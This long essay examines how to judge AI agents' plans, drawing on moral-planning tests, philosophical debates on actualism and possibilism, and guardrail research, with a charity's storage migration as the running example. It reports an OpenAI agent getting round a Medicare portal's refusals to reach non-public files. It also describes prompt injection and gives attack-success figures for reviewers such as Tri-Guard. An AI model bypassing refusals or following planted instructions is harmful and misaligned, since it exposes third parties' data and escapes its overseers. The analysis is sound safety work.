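A cleverer method could skip many selections, but the proof by Lindner and colleagues suggests that no method can always avoid the difficulty. They start from the standard hard puzzle of deciding whether some setting of yes-or-no variables makes a logical formula true. They build a plan with one step for each variable. Keeping the step sets the variable to "yes", and leaving it out sets it to "no". The harm at the end of the plan is avoidable only if some setting makes the formula true, so a fast do-no-harm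 test would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The test of instrumental harm has the same difficulty, except that the program removes sets of effects instead of steps. The double effect test includes the instrumental harm test as one of its conditions, and its other conditions are quick to check. All three tests are therefore co-NP-complete.

The utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of co-NP and is probably larger. To pass a plan, the program must establish that the agent could not have reached any better state, even one that has nothing to do with the plan. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine into more than a billion states, and reaching one of them may take a very long series of actions.

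Lindner and colleagues prove that running the utilitarian test is at least as hard as finding out whether a planning problem can be solved. They take an arbitrary planning problem and add two prizes worth 1 each. The agent can collect the first prize at any time, but it can collect the second only after solving the original problem. A plan that collects only the first prize fails the test if and only if the original problem has a solution.

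These results describe the worst case, and a reviewer can easily check all 32 selections from a five-line plan. For a longer plan, she could check only small selections. A plan with 100 steps has 5,050 selections of one or two steps. Checking these would be enough to find the two clean-up jobs that each delete the same backups, but she would miss three such jobs. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, applies this kind of analysis to ethical theories more broadly to work out what kinds of moral machine are possible.

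Avoiding bad plans from the start may also be better than checking finished ones. In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) developed and compared several ways for a planner to generate plans that pass the do-no-harm test.

### Copy, then delete

Lindner and colleagues do not discuss a case like the charity's, but their definitions are easy to apply to it. The two central steps of the storage plan are "copy, delete". If we consider only the backup folder, it can be at the old provider only, at the new one only, at both, or lost. Only "lost" is a bad fact. Copying puts the folder at both providers, and deleting then leaves it only at the new one, so the plan ends with no bad fact and passes the do-no-harm test.

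Now suppose that the copying fails. The agent has then in effect carried out the plan "delete", and the folder is lost. If the agent hadn't deleted the folder, it would still be at the old provider, so the plan "delete" fails the moral test.

The verdict on the two lines therefore depends on every step succeeding. The tester leaves out steps only to find out whether a harm in the final state was avoidable, not to look for new harms that would arise if a step failed. If the full plan ends without harm, it passes at once.

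An assessor can fill this gap by also running the test on each shortened plan. Copying alone passes but deleting alone fails, so the agent must not delete the folder unless the copying has worked. The assessor could enforce this by making a sound copy a precondition of deletion.

The other tests do less to protect the backups. After a failed copy, "delete" passes the double effect test. Deleting files is neutral, saving money is a good goal, and the final state has a net value of £1,000, using the earlier figures of £3,000 for the saving and £2,000 for rebuilding the backups. The loss is also not a means to the saving, provided the modeller has listed the lower bill as a separate effect of deletion. The test seems seriously flawed here, because the charity could have kept the folder where it was for £500, but none of the five conditions requires an agent to avoid a harm just because it can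 do so cheaply. Walzer's addition to the traditional principle, that people must reduce the harm they foresee, would fix this.

Whether "delete" passes the utilitarian test depends on which options the model includes. If the agent can keep the backup folder and delete the rest, it can reach a state worth 2.5, so the plan fails. If the modeller forgot that option and the only alternative is to do nothing, the plan passes, because deleting is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0.

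### Known effects and assigned values

All five tests assume that the modeller knows what each action does, which for an AI agent means knowing what its tools do. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, which lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that these marks are only advisory, so an assessor can't be sure that a "read-only" tool doesn't change files. The paper also describes small models trained to ask for confirmation before risky actions. A model that had not seen the marks during training learned to associate confirmation with the names of particular tools, and asked for it much less often when using new ones.

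Somebody also has to assign the values, and a harm that nobody listed doesn't get one. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless task but also causes unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. In the planning model, this would be a plan that reaches its goal but ends with a bad fact. It would fail the do-no-harm test if the agent could have avoided the damage by leaving out a step, but only if the modeller had included the unrelated files. The test therefore wouldn't help modellers who hadn't thought of those files, even though they need it most.

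Anthropic's guidance to its model Claude is looser. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude to consider how likely an action is to lead to harm, how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would be its direct cause. Claude must then make a judgement call. This allows it to consider harms that nobody listed, as well as probability, which the five tests omit. But a judgement call is harder to check than a calculation, and two careful assessors could weigh the same considerations and disagree.

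A third limit is that the tests count only the harm left in the final state. If the charity cannot open its files for a day but has them all back by Friday, the final state contains no harm. A modeller can get round this by adding a fact such as "the files have been unavailable", which becomes true when the files go offline and stays true for the rest of the plan, but again she has to think of it in advance.

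### Values that apply throughout a plan

Later work offers a more natural way to judge a plan's intermediate states. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) expresses values in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about a whole sequence of states. Its operators include "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". A value such as "the charity can always open its files" would rule out the day's interruption without any extra facts.

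They also rank the values in levels instead of giving them numbers. To compare two plans, a program starts with the most important level. If one plan satisfies all the values at that level that the other does, and at least one more, it is better. If both satisfy the same values, the program moves to the next level. If each satisfies a value that the other violates, the plans are incomparable, although a modeller can avoid this by counting values instead.

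Their example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds people in its way. It can ask them to move, which takes time, or sound a horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and the next is never to annoy anyone. Its goal is to arrive, preferably without delay. If the goal ranks below both values, the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, the hospital could rank the goal above not annoying people, and the robot would sound the horn. Near the theatre it would still ask, as long as the goal ranks below safety.

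With this method, a program can compare two given plans in polynomial time. A reviewer can therefore quickly check whether the agent's plan is better than an alternative she has in mind, and identify the value that decided the comparison. Certifying that the agent chose the best available plan is much harder, because finding out whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

One weakness is that a plan either satisfies a value or violates it, so losing one file violates "lose no files" as much as losing ten thousand. The ranking's main attraction is that no number of lesser values can outweigh safety, but the ranking would be much harder to defend if actions had uncertain results. The slightest chance of violating a top value could then outweigh everything below it, as with Lee-Stronach's rule of putting respect for people first.

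### Other agents and chance

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) extends the ranked values to several agents whose plans may affect each other. An agent that doesn't know what the others will do can compare its plans by their best possible outcomes or by their worst. To handle the failed copy, a modeller could treat the unreliable network as another agent that may block the copying. If keeping the backups ranks above cutting the bill, an agent that compares worst outcomes would prefer "copy" alone to "copy, delete".

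Either comparison can fail to give an answer. If the old provider might also lose the folder, every plan has the same worst outcome, so comparing worst outcomes gives the agent no reason to prefer the careful one. Comparing best outcomes also fails when several agents share the job of emptying a bin, because each can do nothing and still hope that another will do it.

The paper therefore adds two kinds of blame. An agent is passively to blame for a violation if it could have prevented the violation, given what the other agents did. It is actively to blame if its own plan made the violation certain, whatever the others did. An agent risks passive blame if it leaves the bin, but not if it empties it. In the charity example, this distinction would separate an agent that deleted the only copy from one that watched a clean-up program delete it. The do-no-harm test would excuse the second agent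 entirely. But working out whether an agent would be to blame is also PSPACE-complete, and the paper still assumes that agents have perfect information and that the results of actions are certain.

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) combines rules in temporal logic with Markov decision processes, in which each action leads to various states with given probabilities. The method deals with conflicts between rules when an agent can't be sure what its actions will do. Kasenberg and Scheutz built a version to show that it works in principle.

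*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* gives a version of the Golden Rule for uncertain outcomes. It applies to a policy, which specifies an action for every state the agent might be in. In each state, the expected value for every person in the "moral community" must not fall by more than a tolerance τ as a result of the action:

current expected value − expected value after the action ≤ τ

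With a tolerance of £50, the rule would forbid the agent to delete the originals without checking, because doing so has an expected cost of £100. The rule takes probability into account, but it applies to each action separately rather than to the whole plan, so a series of actions that all pass can still cost the charity far more than £50.

### Formal tests and language models

A language-model agent usually writes its plan in ordinary sentences, whereas a conventional planner needs a list of facts, preconditions and effects. In *Principles2Plan*, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) use a language model to help a person write moral tests in a form that a planner can use. A human expert describes the planning problem and supplies general principles, such as privacy. The language model drafts specific rules from these principles, and the expert reviews and ranks them. The planner then uses the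 rules to make the plan. A mistake in a rule can still get through if the expert misses it.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) instead checks the model's own decisions. Its program describes a state to the language model in words, records the action the model chooses, and works out which states could follow. It repeats this until it has covered every state the model's choices can lead to. It can then check whether those choices could ever result in failures such as a collision or a vehicle running out of fuel. These are safety requirements, not moral tests, but someone could write a rule such as "never leave the charity without a copy" in the same form.

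The word "memoryless" in the title means that the model must choose based on the current state alone. The charity's agent also has its earlier results in its context, so it may act differently in the same state depending on how it got there. A complete check would have to cover the possible histories as well as the states, and there are usually far more histories than states.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys ways to check agents' plans against written requirements. It covers exact methods of this kind and a much less formal one, in which another language model reads the plan and criticises it. This critic needs no list of facts and can read the charity's five lines as they stand. Unlike a formal test, it gives no proof that it has checked every selection of steps, or even that it would give the same verdict twice.

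## Judging a plan that may be changed or abandoned

Anyone who tests a written plan assumes that the agent will carry it out. But agents often run out of budget, meet an obstacle or change course, so a plan that was good as written can turn out badly after the first few steps. Someone approving a first step must therefore decide whether to judge it by the best plan it could begin or by what the agent will actually do next.

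### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers usually discuss this choice through a case that Holly Smith introduced in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the standard version. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. There are three ways it can go:

1. She agrees and reviews the paper, and the student gets a first-rate job offer.
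2. She declines, the student gets mediocre comments from somebody else, and a second-rate offer follows.
3. She agrees but never reviews the paper, and the student gets no offer.

Procrastinate is able to write the review. But if she agrees, she will not write it. Should she agree?

Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she could perform. Their best argument is that people shouldn't escape a duty merely because they are disposed to neglect it. Possibilism also preserves the plausible rule that anyone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A.

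The main objection is that Procrastinate brings about the worst outcome if she does as possibilists say and agrees. The encyclopedia makes that outcome worse by supposing that the student would commit suicide after getting no offers, and possibilists must still say that Procrastinate ought to agree. They reply that she also has a conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write the review. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, thinks that a friend whom she asks for advice should tell her to decline, even though this advice is false. He compares her to a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. This reply may save possibilism, but a reviewer of plans is in the friend's position, so on Feldman's view the reviewer should in effect ignore possibilism when giving a verdict.

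Actualists say that Procrastinate ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if she declined than if she agreed. The view's strength is that it takes into account what people would actually do. One objection is that it is too lenient, since her own laziness removes her duty to help. It can also require terrible acts. If a murderer is able to kill nobody, but will kill ten people later unless he kills one now, actualists have to say that he ought to kill the one.

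Possibilists can also be too lenient. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Apathetic Andy could give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but he will give only if he reads Singer. Playing games and then giving would be as good as reading and then giving, so possibilists permit the games. An assessor of agents has to be stricter. Two storage plans may both end with every file safely copied, but if one relies on the agent remembering to check and the other uses software that blocks deletion until the check is done, the second is better.

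### What the agent can secure now

Securitists take a position in between. They think Procrastinate should treat her future conduct as fixed only if she cannot control it now. She ought to make a firm decision today to write the review, and agree to do it, if that decision would get it written, but she ought to decline if she would fail to write it whatever she decided today. This seems fair, because conduct she cannot now influence is much like another person's. But she can still escape the duty by being unreliable enough, even if writing the review would be easy once she started.

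Jacob Ross raised a further objection, the nonratifiability problem. Sometimes a theory requires a person to do something later but is certain to reverse that requirement before the time comes. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, illustrate it with Alice, whose ex-partner has invited her to a wedding. Attending and staying sober is worth 20, attending and getting drunk −20, going home to work on a paper 15, and going home to play video games 5. Whatever Alice decides now, she would get drunk if she attended and play video games if she went home.

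The best result she can secure now is 5, so securitists must say that she ought to go home and play video games later. But once she is at home, she can secure the 15 by deciding to work, so she then ought to work. What she ought to do has changed, even though she followed securitism and nothing unexpected happened. Ross designed his own version of securitism to avoid such reversals, but Cohen and Timmerman argue that it fails. They add that a fully rational Alice who foresaw the reversal couldn't sincerely decide now to play video games, so securitists may be asking for something she cannot do.

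A reviewer should not treat her forecast of what an agent will do as permission for the agent to do it. Suppose she predicts on Monday that the charity's agent will delete unchecked files on Thursday, whatever it writes in its plan. She should count that against the plan, but she shouldn't treat the deletion as approved, because on Thursday the agent will still be able to check the files before deleting them.

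Hybridists use two kinds of "ought". In *Actualism and possibilism*, Timmerman and Cohen describe Brandi, whose friend Ellen, a mediocre musician, has invited her to a gig. Brandi could go and be supportive, but if she went, she would get irritated and hurt Ellen's feelings. Hybridists say that she *morally* ought to accept and *practically* ought to decline. This protects Ellen from Brandi's bad temper without excusing it. The view also avoids the nonratifiability problem, because the moral duty is always to follow the best series of acts available. Its drawback is that Brandi does wrong if she follows the practical "ought", which is meant to guide her. Cohen and Timmerman claim only a presumptive case for the view, and their encyclopedia entry reports no consensus on any of the four views.

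The disagreement matters less to a reviewer than to Procrastinate. A reviewer decides whether the agent starts but usually can't control what it does on Thursday, so she has to forecast it, as actualists recommend. She isn't excusing her own bad habits, but the agent's developer might be excusing his if he relied on the same forecast, because he can retrain the agent or change the software around it. He shouldn't be able to defend a poor plan by saying that his agent couldn't be trusted to finish a better one.

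### The chance of finishing

Nobody reviewing an agent's plan knows for certain whether the agent will finish. Suppose that finishing is worth 10, starting without finishing is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. If p is the probability of finishing, the expected value of starting is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is positive only if p is greater than one half. In general, if finishing is worth f, an unfinished plan is worth u and declining is worth d, with f the highest and u the lowest, starting is better than declining when

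p > (d − u) / (f − u)

If the unfinished plan were worth −90 instead of −10, the agent should start only if its chance of finishing were above 90%. Oota and colleagues' agents completed their predefined plans on 54% to 73% of simulated household tasks, depending on the model. At those rates, starting would have been worth between 0.8 and 4.6 with an unfinished plan valued at −10, but none of the agents should have started with it valued at −90.

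Cohen and Timmerman (2022) develop this kind of calculation into a theory in *Probabilism*. They argue that a free choice is not settled until someone makes it, so there is no fact about what Procrastinate would do if she agreed, only a probability between 0 and 1. On their view, a person ought to take whichever free act available now has the highest expected value.

The theory explains why actualism seems right in some cases and possibilism in others. Stella, a doctor, can cure Bob with two injections, but the first alone would kill him. In one version of the case, Bob will merely stay ill without treatment. Suppose the cure is worth 10, staying ill 0 and death from the first injection −1,000. Stella should then start only if she is more than 99% likely to give the second injection. In another version, Bob's illness will kill him tomorrow unless she cures him. If the cure is still worth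 10, but doing nothing is worth −1,000 and death from the first injection −1,010, she should start even if she is only 1% likely to give the second.

The theory depends on two contested metaphysical claims, that determinism is false and that the future does not yet exist. Cohen and Timmerman think that if there are facts about what people would freely do, some form of hybridism is the best view. A reviewer can use the calculation without taking a side, because she can base the probabilities on her own uncertainty about the agent. The calculation doesn't fully resolve the complaint about excuses. If Stella can give the second injection but is lazy, her laziness lowers p and may mean she doesn't have to start. Similarly, an AI agent's p depends partly on how well its developer built it, and a low value is a reason to improve the agent as well as to reject the plan.

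### When to reopen a settled plan

Even a plan that was worth starting may need to be reconsidered. Reconsidering takes time, and as Bratman argued, a plan is of little use unless the agent mostly sticks to it. In principle, the agent should reconsider when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. Suppose a question to the charity's manager costs £10 of her time. Asking her about the order of the folders would save almost nothing. But if there is a 5% chance that the backups did not copy, a question that prevents their deletion saves £100 on average.

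The agent can't do this calculation before every step, because the calculation is itself a way of reconsidering the plan. It needs a short list of easily recognised events that usually make reconsidering worthwhile. It also needs to know when it can reconsider alone and when it must go back to the person who approved the plan.

When the manager approves the five lines, she accepts specific steps and risks for a specific saving, and leaves some gaps for the agent to fill. Her approval covers choosing an ordinary provider, but not lowering the threshold from 180 days without a reader to 90, because the plan would then include files that the charity still uses, and she has never considered whether those are worth moving. Her approval doesn't extend to the new plan just because the goal is the same. Similarly, a patient who consents to one operation has not consented to a different one that the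 surgeon thinks of halfway through, even if both would treat the same complaint.

Some changes need no new approval. If the agent finds a folder called "backup" and leaves it in place, the plan becomes safer and the manager can still move the folder later. The agent should tell her, since the saving will be smaller, but it needn't wait for an answer. She can also approve a range of changes in advance, such as any change that leaves at least one checked copy of every file.

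Small changes are harder to handle. An agent that lowers the threshold by ten days at a time reaches 90 days after nine changes, none of which looks important. Chetan Arora, a specialist in software and cybersecurity at Monash University, described a similar drift to The Indian Express. He said that as an agent gains access to more tools, it may end up doing far more than anyone "originally signed off on", although nothing dramatic happens at any one moment. To detect this drift, an assessor should compare the current plan with the last version that somebody approved, not only with the previous version.

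### The Medicare portal

A case from June 2026 shows how a refusal can change a plan. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine went to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Researchers normally use the portal to get aggregated data.

Information about what happened next comes mainly from statements by the Australian government and OpenAI. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had found a way around blocks that were telling it "no" and had reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that the information they reached included aggregate health statistics and internal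 file names. Its review found no evidence that they had accessed patient records. Marles called the impact relatively minor and said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites appeared normal.

According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese complained that OpenAI had not notified the government until 10 September. He also said that investigators would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. The forensic investigation was still open when he and Marles spoke, so their account may change. The government and OpenAI agree that the agent went further than it should have, but their statements do not establish whether it recognised the blocks as a refusal or treated them as another technical fault.

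The original task, looking up public statistics, was harmless. But it relied on the figures being public, and the refusal was evidence that they were not. The agent could reasonably have looked for the same figures in a published report or told its user that the portal would not release them. Getting round the block was a different plan, and approval to look up public statistics did not cover it. Arora told The Indian Express that the system should have recognised an attempt by another route straight after a refusal as a warning sign.

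Renewed approval from the user would not have been enough either. Only the Australian government could permit access to the portal's non-public files, and nobody at OpenAI could do so on its behalf. An agent that goes back for approval has to ask someone entitled to give it. For example, the charity's manager can let the agent delete the charity's files, but not another customer's files on the same server.

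### Four triggers for reassessment

Four events seem to justify stopping to reassess a plan. This list draws on the arguments and cases above and is not an established standard.

1. Someone, or a system acting for them, refuses the agent something. The agent should find out whether it has met a fault or a limit. It may retry after a fault, but it should not look for a way round a limit without permission from whoever set it.
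2. The agent gains a new permission. If the manager gives it an administrator's password so that it can read one locked folder, it can now also delete the whole account. The original assessment assumed that it couldn't.
3. The agent changes its means. A different provider may be a small change, but a different rule for choosing files alters which files are at risk.
4. An irreversible step is next. Even if the plan hasn't changed, this is the last chance to use what the agent has learned since the approval. Before deleting anything, it should check that the copying worked.

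The first three triggers concern changes since the approval, while the fourth applies even when everything has gone as expected. In the storage plan, the fourth is the most likely to save the backups, because a failed copy involves no refusal, new permission or new method.

The agent need not involve a person every time it reassesses the plan. It can compare the copies with the originals and ask the manager only if some are missing. If it sent her a question at every trigger, she might soon approve everything without reading it, and the fourth trigger would give no protection. People should keep their attention for decisions that only they can make or whose consequences others will bear. In August 2026, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency recommended that a human review, approve and monitor agents' actions, particularly where agents may interact with third-party services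 or other users (ASD, 2026).

### Looking back from each possible outcome

A reassessment also needs a method for choosing what to do next. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed one in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007). Before choosing, a person imagines looking back on the choice from each of the main ways it might turn out, and asks whether she could defend it. The procedure has four steps:

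1. List the available options.
2. For each option, describe the important ways in which events might develop afterwards.
3. From the end of each development, ask whether the choice was morally acceptable, given what the person knew when she made it.
4. Choose an option that is acceptable from every one of these viewpoints. If there is none, choose the one whose worst failing is least serious.

The third step differs from avoiding regret. In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a building that he uses only temporarily, and there is never a fire. He can still defend the decision, because the alarm might have saved lives. If there is a fire, he may regret not having installed an even more expensive sprinkler system. But he can still defend his decision not to install one if a fire was unlikely and the sprinklers would have used up money he needed for other things.

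The method allows an assessor to consider things that an expected value leaves out, such as who suffers the loss and whether that person agreed to the risk. It is also much vaguer, because two people may disagree about what is acceptable and the result depends on which developments they think of. The person looking back may use only what she knew beforehand, so the benefit of looking back is probably practical. An assessor may easily accept a 5% risk of losing "some data", but find it harder to imagine explaining to the charity's staff why nobody checked the copies.

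### When copying stops halfway

Suppose the copying job stops on Thursday with half of the marked files copied, and the agent has not yet deleted anything. The bill is due to fall on Friday. Consider only two of the possible outcomes. In one, nobody ever needs the files that did not copy. In the other, the charity's main server fails next week and the staff need the backups.

| Choice on Thursday | Nobody needs the uncopied files | The main server fails |
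|---|---|---|
| Delete all the originals | The charity saves its money, but only by luck | The backups may be gone, and the agent knew that the copying had stopped |
| Delete only the folders that copied completely and passed a check | The charity makes part of the saving | The backups still exist at one provider or the other |
| Delete nothing and ask the manager | The charity pays for a delay it did not need | The backups still exist at the old provider |

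Deleting everything is hard to defend from either viewpoint, because the agent would have ignored a warning even if the result were good. The other two choices are defensible from both. Keeping the marked files for another month costs about £333, a twelfth of their £4,000 yearly cost. If the agent had no idea which half contained the backups, deleting everything would carry an expected loss of £1,000. But the agent should not rely on that estimate, because it can check the list of completed copies.

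The second option has a complication because a backup may consist of several files that are useless separately. If the agent stopped after copying half of them and deleting those originals, the files would all be intact but split between two providers, and the staff might not be able to restore anything. So the agent should check and delete whole folders, not single files.

The answer also depends on what happens if the deadline is missed. If missing Friday would renew the old contract for a full year, keeping all the marked files would cost £4,000, twice the cost of rebuilding the backups, and waiting would no longer be obviously safe. The manager might reasonably decide to give up the backups and rebuild them later, accepting that the charity would be exposed until they were rebuilt. If the server failed during that time, she could defend having taken that risk with her own organisation's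 data, but an agent that had time to ask her could not defend taking it for her.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping is sometimes the worst thing an agent can do. Professor Procrastinate's student and Stella's patient are both worst off when someone starts and does not finish. An agent that stops partway through moving a charity's records to a new database may leave half in each, so staff can't rely on either. The agent in the earlier case that had told the old provider to close the account reported the failed copy and stopped. It had not withdrawn the notice, so the files disappeared the next day.

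In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, ideally, rather than abandon it partway through, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation she has doubts about rather than stop in the middle of it. Anthropic also says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before Claude takes a potentially destructive action.

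This advice works best for concerns that Claude could have had at the beginning. The charity's agent can ask on Monday whether any of the unread files are backups, but it can't yet ask about an error message that will arrive on Thursday.

The calculation also changes once a plan has started. With the earlier values of 10 for finishing, −10 for an unfinished plan and 0 for declining, the agent should not start if its chance of finishing is 20%. If it starts anyway, it can no longer decline, and stopping now is certain to be worth −10. Continuing has an expected value of 20 × 0.2 − 10, or −6, so continuing is better, provided that failing later would be no worse than stopping now. If failing later would instead be worth −30, continuing would be better only if the chance of finishing were above one half.

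A careless agent can begin a plan that nobody should have approved, and then argue correctly that stopping would make matters worse. An assessor may have to let the plan continue, but she should still record that starting it was wrong. Otherwise, agents and their developers would learn that they can get a doubtful plan approved by starting it first.

### The case for always stopping

An agent could use the claim that stopping would do harm as an excuse to continue, which is one reason to prefer a simpler rule, under which it always stops when in doubt. Without that rule, the agent has to judge the harm of stopping when its own judgement is already in question. Training that rewards an agent for completing tasks may also make it too ready to find reasons to continue. It is easier for a person to check afterwards whether an agent stopped than whether it weighed the harms of stopping properly.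 In most office work, an unnecessary stop causes a delay, while an unnecessary deletion may destroy the files.

A strict rule would also encourage better plans. If developers and users knew that an agent might stop after any step, they would arrange its work so that it could stop safely. They could have it copy and check one folder at a time, and give notice to the old provider only after the last folder had arrived. This would also help if the agent stopped for another reason, such as a power cut or an exhausted budget.

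The rule has two serious problems. First, an agent is nearly always in some doubt, so it would hardly finish anything unless somebody specified how much doubt should make it stop. Second, people cannot make every task safe to stop, so an agent that always stopped would sometimes cause exactly the loss it was worried about. Someone who wanted to damage the charity could also plant a false warning at the worst moment.

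Much of the disagreement disappears if stopping means no longer pursuing the goal, but still allows a few steps that leave things safe. Withdrawing the notice to the old provider is one such step, since it doesn't reduce the storage bill and the manager could give notice again the next day. But an agent might describe almost anything as making things safe. The person who approves the plan should therefore also approve the closing steps before the run begins, so that the agent doesn't have to invent them when its judgement is already in doubt.

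An agent should treat an order to stop from someone with authority over it differently from its own doubt. It should obey the order even if it thinks stopping will do harm, and say at once what it has left half done. That person can then decide whether to let it finish, and may know something the agent doesn't. Obeying will occasionally lead to a worse result than continuing would have, but it still seems the better policy while people can't reliably tell a well-founded objection to stopping from a mistaken one. What the agent leaves behind when it is interrupted depends on the plan, though how quickly a person can interrupt it is partly a technical question.

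The closing steps for the charity would fit in a sixth line of the plan. If the agent stopped for any reason, it would delete nothing more, withdraw any notice it had given the old provider, and tell the manager which folders now exist in only one place.

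## Reviewing a plan before it runs

Before an agent acts, a reviewer can examine its goal, the permissions it asks for and the steps in its stated plan, including any that can't be undone. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so if something needs to change, the only work is rewriting the plan.

The permissions deserve as much attention as the steps, because they limit what the agent can do even if it ignores its plan. The charity's agent needs to read the files and write to the new provider's account from the start, but it doesn't need to delete anything until the copies exist, so the manager could withhold permission to delete until Thursday.

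### People who approve plans

People are the obvious reviewers, since they know what they want and have to live with the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well they review plans, analysing the work of 248 people recruited online. Each participant went through six tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking flights, with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Its initial plans were correct for three tasks and faulty for the other three.

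The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plans, another could correct each action during the run, a third could do both, and the last could do neither.

Editing improved one of the faulty plans, made another worse, and damaged all three correct ones. On the alarm task, the agent got the right result 95% of the time with its own plan, but only 75% of the time after participants edited the plan. Over all six tasks, the group that could edit and correct got 56% right and the group that could do neither got 54%, so being able to edit and correct made no clear difference overall.

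Participants were also poor at telling which plans to trust. The currency plan put two exchanges into one step. The software could carry out only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained, so the second exchange never happened. Every run with the unedited plan failed, but 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit it said they trusted it to give the right result. For some other tasks, the study's measure overstates misplaced trust. It counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan had a fault, but the agent completed 78% of those payments correctly without any help from users.

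Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it made the work more demanding and frustrating. The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and the participants were reviewing strangers' errands for a bonus of five pence per good plan. A manager reading a plan for her own files knows more and has more to lose. Still, the results are evidence against simply giving a person a plan and an edit button. She would probably do better with a few specific questions, such as which folders the charity could not do without.

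### What an automated reviewer does

Most automated reviewers are guardrails built on another language model, and they usually review one action at a time. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full proposed tool call, and notes on the tool's effects. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't mislead it with a persuasive excuse or help it with an honest explanation.

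This checker returns only "allow" or "block", and a block ends the run. A crash or timeout in the checker also counts as a block. This is cautious for an experiment, but in live work it could leave a job half done. *OSGuard* (2026) uses a guardrail that separates unsafe actions from actions merely unrelated to the task, which may need a correction more than an alarm.

The guardrail in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) sorts actions into four levels of risk. Routine actions go ahead. For slightly riskier ones, the agent must narrow the action or state its scope. At the third level, it must justify the action and ask the user to confirm it if it affects sensitive data, outside accounts or anything that will persist. At the fourth, the guardrail blocks the action or has the agent plan again. Under this policy, the charity's agent would need confirmation before copying as well as before deleting. Copying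 leaves the originals intact but sends the charity's records to another company, which is easy to overlook when the main worry is losing them.

### Tri-Guard

A guardrail that can only block works poorly when part of a task is harmless. Suppose the charity's agent looks up storage prices on a web page where somebody has hidden an instruction to email the donor list to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent will read. Ending the run would protect the donors, but it would also stop the agent from reducing the storage bill.

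Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built a reviewer called Tri-Guard that can ask for a revision instead. Before each action, it receives the user's task, the steps so far, the available tools, the proposed action and the agent's short explanation of it. It writes an analysis of what the user wants, whether something has misled the agent, what the action would do, whether the action serves the user, and whether earlier results contained planted instructions. It then gives one of three decisions:

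- **Proceed.** The software carries out the action.
- **Update.** The software adds the analysis to the agent's context, and the agent proposes a new action for Tri-Guard to check. If three rounds of this do not produce an acceptable action, the run ends.
- **Refuse.** The agent has to decline the task in plain words, and the run ends.

When Tri-Guard asked for an update, the next round settled the matter 93% of the time.

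Tri-Guard is Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, with extra training. Sun's group had agents carry out harmless, harmful and mixed tasks, and labelled each run with the right decision based on the tools the agent had used. GPT-5.4 then wrote analyses, and the researchers discarded any that reached the wrong decision. Tri-Guard learned to imitate the rest.

They tested it with four agents on two test sets, Agent Security Bench and AgentHarm. For Agent Security Bench, they combined 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attackers' instructions, which they planted either in the user's request or in a tool's result. AgentHarm contains openly harmful requests and harmless ones. Its harm score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the harmful tasks the agent completed. The table gives averages over the four agents and includes results for the same small model without the extra training.

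| Result | No reviewer | Untrained reviewer | Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the request succeeds | 79.9% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| User's own task completed despite it | 15.4% | 26.3% | 64.5% |
| Attack in a tool's result succeeds | 69.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| User's own task completed despite it | 41.5% | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| Harm score on harmful requests | 47.8 | 9.9 | 13.0 |

The untrained reviewer is safer than Tri-Guard on every measure, but it is much less useful because it mostly makes the agent give up. Averaged over both kinds of attack, training raised the share of successful attacks from 5.5% to 10.4% and the share of completed tasks from 26% to 69%. On these figures, Tri-Guard is the better choice unless a successful attack is more than about eight and a half times as bad as a completed task is good. A leak of donor records could easily be that bad. But every one of these cases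 included an attack, and attacks are much rarer in ordinary use.

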